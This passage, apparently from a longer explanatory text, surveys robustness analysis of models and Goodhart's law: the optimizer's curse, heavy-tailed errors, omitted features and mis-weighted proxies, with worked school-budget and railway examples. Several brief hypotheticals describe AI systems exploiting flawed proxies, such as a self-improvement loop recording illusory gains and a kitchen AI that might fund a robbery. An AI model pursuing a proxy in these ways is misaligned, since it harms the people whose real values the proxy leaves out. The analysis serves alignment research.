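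This argument requires the two false assumptions to be independent, so that there is no prior reason to expect them to distort the result in the same way. Kuorikoski and colleagues compare the models to separate instruments or experiments. When instruments with unrelated faults agree, they are unlikely to all be wrong.

#### The assumptions that remain

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected in 2011 that modellers never replace all their false assumptions, so the result could depend on one that remains. They also objected that models of the same subject are rarely independent, since the people who build them use the same mathematical tools.

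One of their examples is a theorem that several types of auction bring the seller the same revenue on average. The theorem still holds under many changes to its assumptions, but it fails if bidders' valuations are not independent of each other. The valuations of bidders for an oil field, for example, would not be independent, because the bidders are all trying to estimate the same quantity of oil.

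Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, replied that no model could meet the demand to remove every falsehood, because only reality contains none. They regard the auction theorem as a success for the method, because the analysis identifies the assumption that the theorem depends on, which economists know is false. They also expect scientists to try to overturn their rivals' results, which makes it more likely that someone will test a weak assumption.

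They conceded part of the objection about independence, agreeing that robustness analysis won't help if everyone in a field builds on the same core assumptions and never questions them. They also said that the method makes sense only when the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic, and that it can't replace empirical tests.

#### Why models differ from instruments

The comparison with instruments has a more basic weakness, which is that the fact a model predicts does not cause the model's result. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, imagines stepping on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all wrong by the same amount. If the person really weighs 300 pounds, the agreement is no coincidence, because the weight causes every reading. But even if poison really does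 increase the number of prey in a field, that does not explain why a set of false equations implies that it will.

Harris also argues that the models' results cannot be independent in the way the 2010 argument requires. Once a modeller learns that the shared core produces a result with one simplification, the core is more likely to produce that result with another. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts this criticism but maintains that robustness can still increase confidence a little. It says modellers would have to show that every false assumption is independent only if they wanted a high degree of confidence.

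In 2018 the philosopher Jonah Schupbach tried to explain when a new test is valuable without requiring tests to be independent. On his account, a new test is valuable if it rules out a rival explanation that earlier tests left open. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water, and one suggestion was that they had some kind of sexual drive. Scientists later saw the same motion in inorganic particles, which ruled out a sexual drive and strengthened Einstein's explanation that water molecules were hitting the grains.

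Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, agrees that Schupbach's account works for the experiments on pollen but doubts that it applies to most models. Suppose two models of an epidemic both predict that a measure will end it. To explain why they agree, we would need to claim both that the measure really works and that both models are adequate for finding out whether it does. Harris argues that the account therefore fails when models make incompatible assumptions about the same system, as they often do in epidemiology, economics and climate science.

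#### Lehtinen's two rules

In 2025 Brian McLoone joined Orzack and Sober in raising a new objection. When a model implies a result, the implication is a truth of logic. Standard probability theory describes a perfect reasoner who already knows all such truths and so could learn nothing by deriving a result again. The three concluded that existing accounts had not shown how robustness could raise the probability of anything.

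In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen (2026) responds with two rules for imperfect reasoners. Modellers should become more confident that a result depends on an assumption when they derive the result from a new set of assumptions that includes it, and less confident when they derive the result without it.

The first derivation of the Volterra principle assumed that prey cannot hide. A later derivation assumed that they can and reached the same result, so the principle does not depend on whether prey can hide. This makes it more likely that the principle depends on what the two derivations have in common, including the way each species affects the other's growth. The second derivation adds little if everyone already expected hiding to be irrelevant. Repeating the original derivation would add nothing, although repeating an experiment can be worthwhile.

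Lehtinen claims only that robustness raises confidence in the link between the core and the result. That confidence may still be low. Evidence about the world has to come from elsewhere, but robustness can help show what that evidence supports. If climate models reproduce past warming and predict future warming from the same components, evidence about the past can support the prediction. Removing the core is also a useful test. Climate models without the effect of carbon dioxide typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C, which suggests that this effect produces the warming in the models that succeed.

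This modest reading resolves much of the dispute. Levins accepts that observation must support the core, as do Kuorikoski and colleagues, and Orzack and Sober's argument does not rule out learning what the core implies. Harris's criticism still counts against treating ten models that agree as if they were ten measurements. For someone making a decision, the analysis is often most useful for identifying which assumptions the conclusion depends on, since those are the ones worth checking.

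### Several models of the same values

The method can also test conclusions about what people want. Suppose a school authority can spend up to 10 million on teaching and books and currently spends 2 million on each. Let *x* and *y* be the spending on teaching and books, in millions. The authority does not know how parents weigh the two, so it tries three value models. The first, 2*x* + *y*, gives teaching twice the weight of books, and the second, *x* + 2*y*, does the reverse. The third, min(*x*, *y*), is the smaller of the two amounts and assumes that teaching and books are useful only in combination.

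| Spending on teaching and books | 2*x* + *y* | *x* + 2*y* | min(*x*, *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| (10, 0) | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | 15 | 15 | 5 |

All three models rank (3, 3) above (2, 2). This is an instance of a robust theorem that raising spending on both goods is an improvement if parents are better satisfied whenever both rise. The theorem holds for countless other models with different weights and mathematical forms, so the authority can act on it without finding out which model is right.

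A change can be an improvement under every model even though each model has a different best budget. The first model's best budget spends everything on teaching, the second's spends everything on books, and the third's spends 5 million on each. If the third model is correct, adopting either of the other two budgets leaves the schools with a true value of 0, which is worse than the 2 they have now.

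The authority would have missed the problem if it had varied only the weights. The models 1.1*x* + *y*, 2*x* + *y* and 3*x* + *y* all give the highest score to (10, 0), so this recommendation has parameter robustness across all weights that favour teaching. But it depends on adding the two amounts together, and changing the weights would not reveal that. Houkes and Vaesen's objection implies that agreement among models is weak evidence if the models are poorly chosen.

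It is also harder to say which assumptions are merely convenient. Adding up the amounts makes the mathematics easy, but it also treats preferences for the two as independent, which is a substantial claim about what parents want. In a value model, an assumption made for convenience can determine which option comes out best. Harris notes a similar difficulty in science, where one mathematical form can be closer to the truth than another even if none is exactly right. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, argues more generally that tractability assumptions do not all raise the same concern, so robustness analysis cannot settle them all.

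The authority could make only those changes that are improvements under all three models. If one of the three is correct, every such change is a real improvement. This is the only situation in which Orzack and Sober accept that agreement among models guarantees the result. But the rule does not lead to the best budget. Under all three models, (7, 3) is better than the present (2, 2), but no further change from (7, 3) is an improvement under all three. If the third model is correct, (7, 3) has a true value of 3, compared with 5 for the best budget.

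Economists have made robustness a condition for basing tax advice on a model, and AI researchers combine several reward models in the hope that their errors will differ. Neither practice catches a mistake that all the models share. For instance, none of the authority's three models includes school meals. If the extra 2 million for teaching and books comes from the meals budget, all three will rate the change as an improvement, even if parents would rather have kept the meals.

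## How optimization seeks out a model's errors

A school authority can't remove every error from its value model, but some errors matter much more than others once it searches for the option with the highest score. Underrating an option the authority would have rejected anyway doesn't change its choice. But if the model overrates a bad option enough to rank it first, the authority may do great harm by choosing it, even if the model is right about everything else.

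### Small errors on every option

If the model's score for every feasible option is within ε of the option's true value, regret is at most 2ε. To prove this, let *u* be true value and *m* the model's score. Among the feasible options, let *b* be the best and *s\** the one with the highest score.

- The model underrates *b* by at most ε, so *u*(*b*) ≤ *m*(*b*) + ε.
- No option scores higher than *s\**, so *m*(*b*) ≤ *m*(*s\**).
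- The model overrates *s\** by at most ε, so *m*(*s\**) ≤ *u*(*s\**) + ε.

Together, these give *u*(*b*) ≤ *u*(*s\**) + 2ε. If no score is off by more than 0.01, the authority loses at most 0.02, no matter how many options it searches.

The limit can't be lower. If two plans have true values of 0.52 and 0.50 and the model scores both at 0.51, the authority may pick the worse one and lose the full 0.02. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) uses a similar example and extends the result to an agent that makes a long series of choices. If the agent multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor of γ, its total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If each step is worth at most 1, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.2 out of a possible total of 10.

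*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a more general bound that separates underrating from overrating. It implies that regret is at most the amount by which the model underrates the best option, plus the largest amount by which it overrates any option. In the example of three teaching plans from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the model underrates plan A, the best, by 0.28, scoring it at 0.62 instead of 0.9. It overrates drilling by 0.24, scoring it at 0.64 instead of 0.4. The bound is therefore 0.52, and the actual regret is 0.5.

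The model also underrates plan B, but the authority would have chosen drilling even if the model had scored plan B at zero. An error that is the same for every option does no harm either, because adding 0.3 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

To keep regret low, the model must have at least one good option that it doesn't underrate by much, and it must not greatly overrate any option. The second condition is much harder to meet. Buckman and colleagues, who study AI systems that learn from a fixed set of records, point out that even unlimited records of a nearly ideal strategy contain little information about the alternatives. They argue that in most real tasks, bad strategies far outnumber good ones, and there is little data about most of the bad ones. So if a strategy ranks first because the model overrates it, it is likely to be bad.

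### A large error on one option

Cross and colleagues ask what can go wrong if a model is right about most options but may be badly wrong about the rest. They call a proxy catastrophic if increasing optimization pressure eventually reduces true value to its minimum, whatever method the optimizer uses.

Their simplest case has a finite number of options, with values from 0 for the worst imaginable outcome to 1 for a perfect one. Before using a model, its developers make sure it is wrong about no more than a certain share of the options. If people rate no option as perfect and do not rate all options equally, one wrong score is enough to make a model catastrophic. The proof takes the true values and changes the score of the worst option to 1.

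In their example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight on. Turning slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | Human value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

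The proxy is right about three of the four settings, but an optimizer that follows it crashes the trains. To exclude this proxy, the developers would have to require an error rate below one in four, which here means no errors. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, so the developers would then have to rule out an error rate of one in a million.

Perfect options provide some protection. Suppose people rated the first setting at 1 instead of 0.9. A proxy that was wrong only about the crash would give both settings the top score, and an optimizer might choose either. The proxy would be catastrophic only if it also underrated the perfect setting. In general, if people's ratings take at least three values, a catastrophic proxy must have one more error than there are perfect options.

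Cross and colleagues also consider outcomes that vary continuously, as budgets do. The developers draw outcomes at random and count an error only if it is larger than some tolerance. No matter how small the tolerance is, or how rarely errors are allowed to exceed it, some catastrophic proxy still passes. The proof constructs one by adding a narrow spike to the true values at the worst outcome, which raises that outcome's score to 1. A random sample is less likely to land on the spike if it is narrower.

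Such a spike has to be very steep. If the authority knew that the model's error changes only gradually between similar budgets, it could check evenly spaced budgets and bound the error everywhere, which would restore the 2ε guarantee. But it might need a huge number of checks, since ten possible amounts for each of ten budget items make ten billion budgets.

These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist but do not establish how likely they are. Cross and colleagues describe their spiked proxy as not particularly natural, and expect that the most natural proxies that pass a strict test would serve people well. To calculate the risk, they would need to know which proxies training tends to produce.

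The junction example shows how different the two questions can be. Suppose an error raises the score of one setting, chosen at random, to 1. Choosing the first setting does no harm, while the others have a regret of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, and the trains crash one time in four. With twenty switches and only one setting that causes a crash, the same kind of error would cause a crash less than once in a million times. A model with thousands of such errors would be more dangerous, because it would be more likely to overrate the setting that causes the crash.

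### Low average error

Developers usually test a model by its average error on data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs an example in which this error is tiny but the model's top choice is worthless. In a version using the school budget, a school's true value rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as money moves from books to teaching, until 99% of the book budget has been moved. The value then falls steeply to 0 as the last 1% is moved. The authority tries every level of spending equally often, measures the results perfectly and fits a straight line that starts at zero.

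The line fits very well, with a mean squared error of about 0.003, and it accounts for 96% of the variation in true value. But its highest prediction, 0.995, comes when nothing is left in the book budget, where the true value is 0.

More data would not help, since the example already assumes an unlimited amount. Checking the result with a second model fitted to new data would not help either, because the second line would be the same as the first. Bastani and colleagues accept that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but they needed it because their example has only one quantity to vary. They argue that models with many inputs leave far more room for such errors.

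Researchers also tested a more realistic case, in which officials assign refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work. They simulated data in which no assignment could do better than a random one. A published method that uses a predictive model to evaluate its own recommendations still estimated a gain in employment of around 60%. Studies of real refugees had used similar methods and reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method used in those studies could have produced such estimates even if there were no gains. It does not show that the reported gains were false, and one of the teams behind those studies has since confirmed gains with a method that does not depend on a predictive model.

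Average error is a poor guide because optimization changes how often each option occurs. Only 2% of schools drill their pupils, so the error on drilling has a weight of 0.02 in the model's average error. If the authority makes every school drill, that error counts fifty times as much. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) accounts for this effect in a bound for reward models, which combines the reward model's error on its training data with a factor that measures how far the AI system's outputs have moved from that data.

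Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model with a low average error can still lead to high regret, but that a low enough average error rules this out. The same reasoning explains both results. Suppose every option makes up at least a share *p* of the data, and the average size of the model's errors is δ. No single error can then be larger than δ/*p*, so regret is at most 2δ/*p*. If the rarest option makes up 2% of the data and the average error is 0.001, regret is at most 0.1. If the rarest option makes up only one part in a million, the same average error no longer guarantees low regret.

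A model can also be accurate near the present situation and fail further away. A reader's comment on the essay *Constructing Goodhart* suggests an example from calculus. The function *e*^(−*x*²) has its maximum of 1 at *x* = 0, and near there it is close to 1 − *x*² + *x*⁴/2. For *x* between −0.5 and 0.5, this approximation is off by less than 0.003. An optimizer that uses it to search from −1.4 to 1.4 still finds the right answer, 0, even though the errors are larger toward the ends of that range. One that searches from −2 to 2 picks an end of the range, where the approximation gives 5 and the function is only about 0.02. A proxy that was safe can therefore become dangerous when the optimizer gains new options, even if the proxy itself stays the same.

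### The optimizer's curse

In all these examples, the error is where it does the most harm. But even when errors arise by chance and the model is unbiased, it tends to overestimate the value of its top choice. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

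With independent, normally distributed errors, the average overestimate rises from 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options to 1.54 for ten. It keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly.

When the options differ in value, the best one is more likely to have the highest estimate, and the overestimate shrinks. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, a decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 standard deviations on average. With a gap of two standard deviations, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.21. The overestimates come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), which fixed a simulation mistake that had made the original figures much too low.

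The curse is also weaker when the options share errors. Suppose two plans are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the average overestimate is zero.

The winner's curse can also arise when options are tested one at a time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that improve a test result. Suppose a change reduces performance by 1, and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The test will show an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53, so the harmful change looks like a gain of 0.53 on average. If most proposed changes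 are harmful, the system can record a series of improvements while it gets worse.

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker expected beforehand. Suppose the true values of plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One plan is estimated at 2, with an error of standard deviation 1, and another at 1.5, with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The rule reduces the first estimate to 1 and the second to 1.2, so the second plan is the better choice. If all the estimates and prior expectations were equally uncertain and the plans looked equally promising beforehand, the rule would lower the high estimates without changing the ranking. The correction depends on knowing how true values and errors are distributed, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker would get that information.

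### Light and heavy tails

How much random error matters under strong optimization depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution has light tails if the probability of more extreme values falls quickly, as in the normal distribution, and heavy tails if it falls slowly. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) studies a proxy that equals true value plus an independent error.

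If true value and error are both normal with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real on average. A school that scores 6 points above the mean is, on average, 3 points better than the mean, and the other 3 points are error. More generally, the real share of the gain equals true value's share of the total variance. If the error has three times the variance of true value, that share falls to a quarter, but higher scores still mean higher true value on average.

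When true value and error are both normally distributed, an extreme score usually comes from a moderately extreme amount of each, because one very extreme draw is much less likely than two moderately extreme ones. With standard deviations of 1, for example, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from a true value of 3 and an error of 3 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 6. With heavy tails, an extreme score usually comes almost entirely from one of the two. If their tails are equally heavy, it is equally likely to be the value or the error. If the error has much heavier tails, it is nearly always the error.

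Even a few large errors can have this effect. Suppose true value and most errors have a standard deviation of 1, but 1% of schools are measured faultily, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the average true value of schools with a given score, where 0 is the average school.

| Proxy score | True value, no faulty measurements | True value, 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
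| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

The faulty measurements hardly matter for scores up to 4, but they account for about nine in ten scores of 6. Roughly one school in 360 scores above 6, so an authority that tested the proxy on fifty schools would probably notice nothing wrong. If it picked the top school out of a thousand, it would probably pick one whose score came from a faulty measurement.

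Thomas and Kwa study the limit in which the optimizer accepts only higher and higher scores. If the error has heavy tails that are sufficiently heavier than those of true value, expected true value falls back to that of an option picked at random. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it is milder than the catastrophes Cross and colleagues describe, which end at the worst option. If the error's tails are lighter than those of an exponential distribution, expected true value keeps rising toward the maximum true value, or without limit if there is no maximum.

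*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

Thomas and Kwa's results depend on errors being unrelated to true value. If they are unrelated, choosing options with high scores never does worse on average than choosing at random. Thomas and Kwa doubt that this assumption holds in practice because, for example, more complicated plans are likely to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate. They point out that if error and value are related, an optimized plan can be worse than a random one, even if the evaluator is unbiased.

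Light tails may give no protection when the largest errors tend to occur where true value is lowest. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* analyses such a case. As optimization increases, true value falls towards zero, its lowest possible level, and it falls faster when the error has lighter tails. In schools, for example, drilling raises exam scores by taking time from other lessons, so the schools with the most inflated scores may also teach the least. The same can happen whenever a model leaves out something people value and the optimizer can raise its score by sacrificing it.

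## Leaving out things people value, or weighing them wrongly

A school authority may care whether pupils enjoy school but leave enjoyment out of its value model because it is hard to measure, or include it and give it too little weight. Leaving it out is dangerous if the authority can raise its score by diverting money and time from enjoyment. Giving it the wrong weight may do almost no harm, or as much as leaving it out, depending on how wrong the weight is and what choices the authority has.

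### What happens to an omitted feature

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who relies on a robot to improve the world but can't list everything they care about. The model describes each state of the world with one number for each feature the person values. True value goes up whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. Each feature has a lower bound. Raising any feature takes more resources, and a state is feasible only if the total resources it requires stay within a fixed limit.

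The person gives the robot a proxy that includes only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. If one were still above its lower bound, the robot could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy score, then use the resources saved to increase a feature in the proxy. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final. The argument works no matter how much people value the omitted feature or how small the gain in score is.

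Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose none of the four can fall below zero, and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

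| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well, because the site has too little revenue and engagement. After the second row, the site is overoptimizing. The last step adds 0.07 each to revenue and engagement but removes all remaining diversity and well-being.

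The theorem assumes that every feature uses up resources the robot could spend elsewhere, which isn't always true. Tired pupils do badly in exams, so an authority that cares only about scores still has a reason to let them sleep. Omitting a feature is also harmless if the optimizer can't affect it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted features stay fixed, and the proxy values the others correctly, any gain in the proxy is a real gain.

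Even when an omitted feature falls to its minimum, people may lose nothing. Neth gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*, that can't be negative and can add up to at most 5. True value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. Maximizing the proxy leads to *x* = 0 and *y* = 5, which is also the best outcome for true value.

### When an omission leaves people worse off

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked for a condition under which an incomplete proxy is sure to do harm. Neth calls their condition Compactness. It concerns the set of states that stay within the resource limits and reach at least a given level of true value, ignoring the lower bounds. For every such level, the set must include its boundary and not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach states that either exceed the resource limits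 or are bad. Diminishing returns are a typical reason, since each further sacrifice of one feature yields less and less of another.

If Compactness holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy can push true value below any given level, as long as an omitted feature can fall far enough. This result is not guaranteed without Compactness.

Neth tests the condition on a world with two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True value is *x* + *y*, and neither feature can fall below zero. A state is feasible if 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses up twice as much of this limit as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each feature, and its true value is about 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness gives about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so the true value is about 4.25.

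Optimizing this proxy makes the world worse if it starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6, but slightly better if it starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so Neth concludes that it is too weak to explain why proxies fail. Compactness implies harm only if the lower bounds are low enough. If beauty could fall to −1, maximizing happiness would lead to a true value of 3.29, worse than either starting point. If beauty could fall to −10, the true value would end at −5.68.

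Neth also argues that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes any measure of value that has a minimum. If true value can never fall below zero, then the set of feasible states with a true value of at least zero includes every feasible state. That set extends forever, because the features can keep falling when one ignores the lower bounds, so Compactness fails. But one can rescale *x* + *y* to lie always between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than others. Maximizing happiness still leads to the same corner, which is still worse than (3, 3).

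#### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Since optimizing the proxy pushes all the omitted features to their minimum, it can't reach any of those states. People end up with less value than they could have had, although they may still be better off than before the optimization.

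Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points because the best state includes beauty. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), because a world without beauty can be worth 4.25.

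Neth defines a measure of loss to go with each condition. Ideal proxy loss is the same as regret. Here it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40, whatever the starting point. If people could find out the true value function and maximize it while giving up less than 2.40 in value, it would be worth doing. Actual proxy loss is the true value of the present state minus the true value of the state that maximizes the proxy. It is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, starting from (2, 2).

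These conditions also assume less about value than Compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others. The two measures of loss, however, need a numerical scale of value.

To support Actual Balance, Neth describes a university department that tries to maximize the number of papers it publishes. Its papers now have some significance. It might do well to publish more papers that are each a little less significant, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing all significance. Similarly, he thinks the world may be far from ideal but is balanced enough that stripping out everything we can't measure would make it worse.

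This argument is more convincing for a school that works reasonably well than for one that is failing, because a failing school has less to lose. The argument also depends on how far the omitted features can fall. If something kept beauty from falling below 2, maximizing happiness would lead to (4, 2), which is worth 6, the same as (3, 3). The theorem describes where the process ends but not how long the decline takes, and people may change the proxy or stop before the end.

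The theorem also covers a proxy that people don't value at all and use only because it has correlated with something they do value. Suppose an authority cares only about understanding but maximizes exam scores, because pupils who understand more have usually scored higher. The proxy omits understanding, so if lessons that build understanding compete with exam practice for time, optimization pushes understanding to its minimum. Neth suggests this helps explain why correlations often disappear under optimization pressure.

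### Including everything but trading it off wrongly

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* made the danger of leaving out something people value well known among AI researchers. In one of his examples, the designers of a powerful AI system forget to include boredom, and the future becomes endlessly repetitive. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, which explains the work of Cross and colleagues for a wider audience, discusses what can go wrong if the designers forget nothing.

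Cross and colleagues define a tradeoff proxy as a value model that increases with every feature people value but may have the wrong exchange rate between features. For example, true value might be 2*a* + *b* and the proxy *a* + 2*b*. Maximizing such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no feature can rise without another falling. This rules out pure waste, but some states on the frontier may have much lower true value than others.

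They prove that the worst case depends on the worst point on the frontier. When the features can vary only within a finite range, some tradeoff proxy pushes true value down to a level η or lower if and only if some point on the frontier has a true value of η or less. To prove this, they take any point on the frontier and construct a proxy that increases with every feature and has its highest feasible score at exactly that point.

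The essay's example is an AI system that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget. Its designers train it to care about the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. One end of the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and some tradeoff proxy ranks it highest. The training guarantees only that the system wants more of both, not that it will choose the compromise its designers may have expected. The essay adds that in a real restaurant, these two goals would also leave out other things people value, so a system that cared only about meals and satisfaction might fund a robbery of a richer restaurant.

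In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, the worst points on the frontier are the two corners, each worth 4.25. Maximizing any tradeoff proxy therefore improves on a start at (2, 2), but may not improve on a start at (3, 3). It could push true value to its minimum only if the frontier contained a point that was not better in every respect than even one other feasible state. Cross and colleagues think such cases are possible but unnatural. Neth's world has no such point, since every state on the frontier is better than having neither happiness nor beauty.

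The theorem proves that a bad tradeoff proxy exists, but doesn't show that anyone is likely to adopt one. Suppose the proxy is a weighted sum of happiness and beauty, and its only mistake is giving happiness too much weight.

| Weight of happiness relative to beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 0.06 |
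| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 0.64 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 2.40 |

Optimizing a model that gives happiness twice the correct weight loses less than 3% of the best possible value. The weight has to be 19 times too high before the result is as bad as leaving beauty out.

### When wrong weights are cheap

Economists often assume that value rises with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling of the amount spent on something adds the same value. Suppose a school authority divides a fixed budget between teaching and books in shares *f*₁ and *f*₂. Let the true weights of teaching and books be *w*₁ and *w*₂, which add up to 1. True value is *w*₁ log *f*₁ + *w*₂ log *f*₂, plus a constant that depends on the size of the budget. It is highest when each share equals its weight.

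If the authority believes the weights are *v*₁ and *v*₂, it will spend those shares instead. Its regret is then

*w*₁ log(*w*₁/*v*₁) + *w*₂ log(*w*₂/*v*₂).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true weights from the assumed ones, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. The same formula works for any number of features. With natural logarithms, one can convert the regret into the budget cut that would do equal harm if the authority spent the rest perfectly. The table does this for true weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

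| Assumed weights | Regret | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 1 and 0 | no limit | 100% |

An authority that puts 60% of its money into teaching instead of 50% does about as much harm as a 2% budget cut. If it leaves books out of the model, it spends nothing on them and the regret has no limit.

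Neglecting something important is worse than overrating something unimportant. If the true weights are 0.99 and 0.01 and the authority assumes they are equal, its regret is 0.64. Its regret rises to 1.61 if the true weights are equal and it assumes they are 0.99 and 0.01. An authority that isn't sure whether a feature matters therefore has some reason to give it a moderate weight.

The loss is unlimited partly because the formula uses a logarithm, which makes a school without books infinitely bad. If value instead rises with the square root of spending, and the true weights are equal, leaving out books loses 29% of the best possible value. The omission is much worse than a small error in the weights under both formulas, but how much worse depends on the formula.

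#### Flat maxima

Small errors do little harm in these examples because the best choice spends something on everything and true value changes smoothly around it. True value is therefore nearly flat close to the best choice, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. When the true weights are equal, assuming 0.55 and 0.45 loses 0.005, and doubling the error to 0.6 and 0.4 loses about four times as much.

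Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, call this the problem of flat maxima, and say that researchers had already rediscovered it, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times. It was a problem for psychologists who paid people to give accurate answers, because the payments gave people little reason to be precise. Suppose a person forecasts whether an event will happen, and the payment is 1 minus the square of the forecast's error. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect 0.79 for giving that answer and 0.78 for answering 60%. Flat maxima are reassuring for someone who has to guess the weights in a value model, because small errors in the weights also lose little value.

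#### Corner solutions

That reassurance does not apply to corner solutions, where the best choice is at the edge of the feasible range and at least one feature gets as little as possible. In Neth's example with true value *x* + 2*y* and a total of 5 to divide, the best choice is to put everything into *y*. Any weighted sum that gives *y* slightly more weight than *x* leads to the same choice, so a large error in the weights may lose no true value. But if the model gives *x* slightly more weight, optimizing it puts everything into *x*, and true value falls from 10 to 5.

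A jump doesn't always lose much value. If true value were *x* + 1.02*y*, choosing the wrong corner would give 5 instead of 5.1. When a model has the right form and its weights are nearly right, its scores are nearly right too, so the 2ε bound limits the loss.

A model with the wrong form can do great harm even if its weights are nearly perfect. Suppose true value follows the logarithmic formula with equal weights, but the authority maximizes a weighted sum of its spending, with weights of 0.51 for teaching and 0.49 for books. Moving money from books to teaching always raises that sum, so the authority spends nothing on books. Using the same weights in the logarithmic model would have lowered true value by only 0.0002. Nearly all the harm comes from adding up the amounts, which ignores the fact that people value more of something less when they already have a lot of it.

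#### Equal weights

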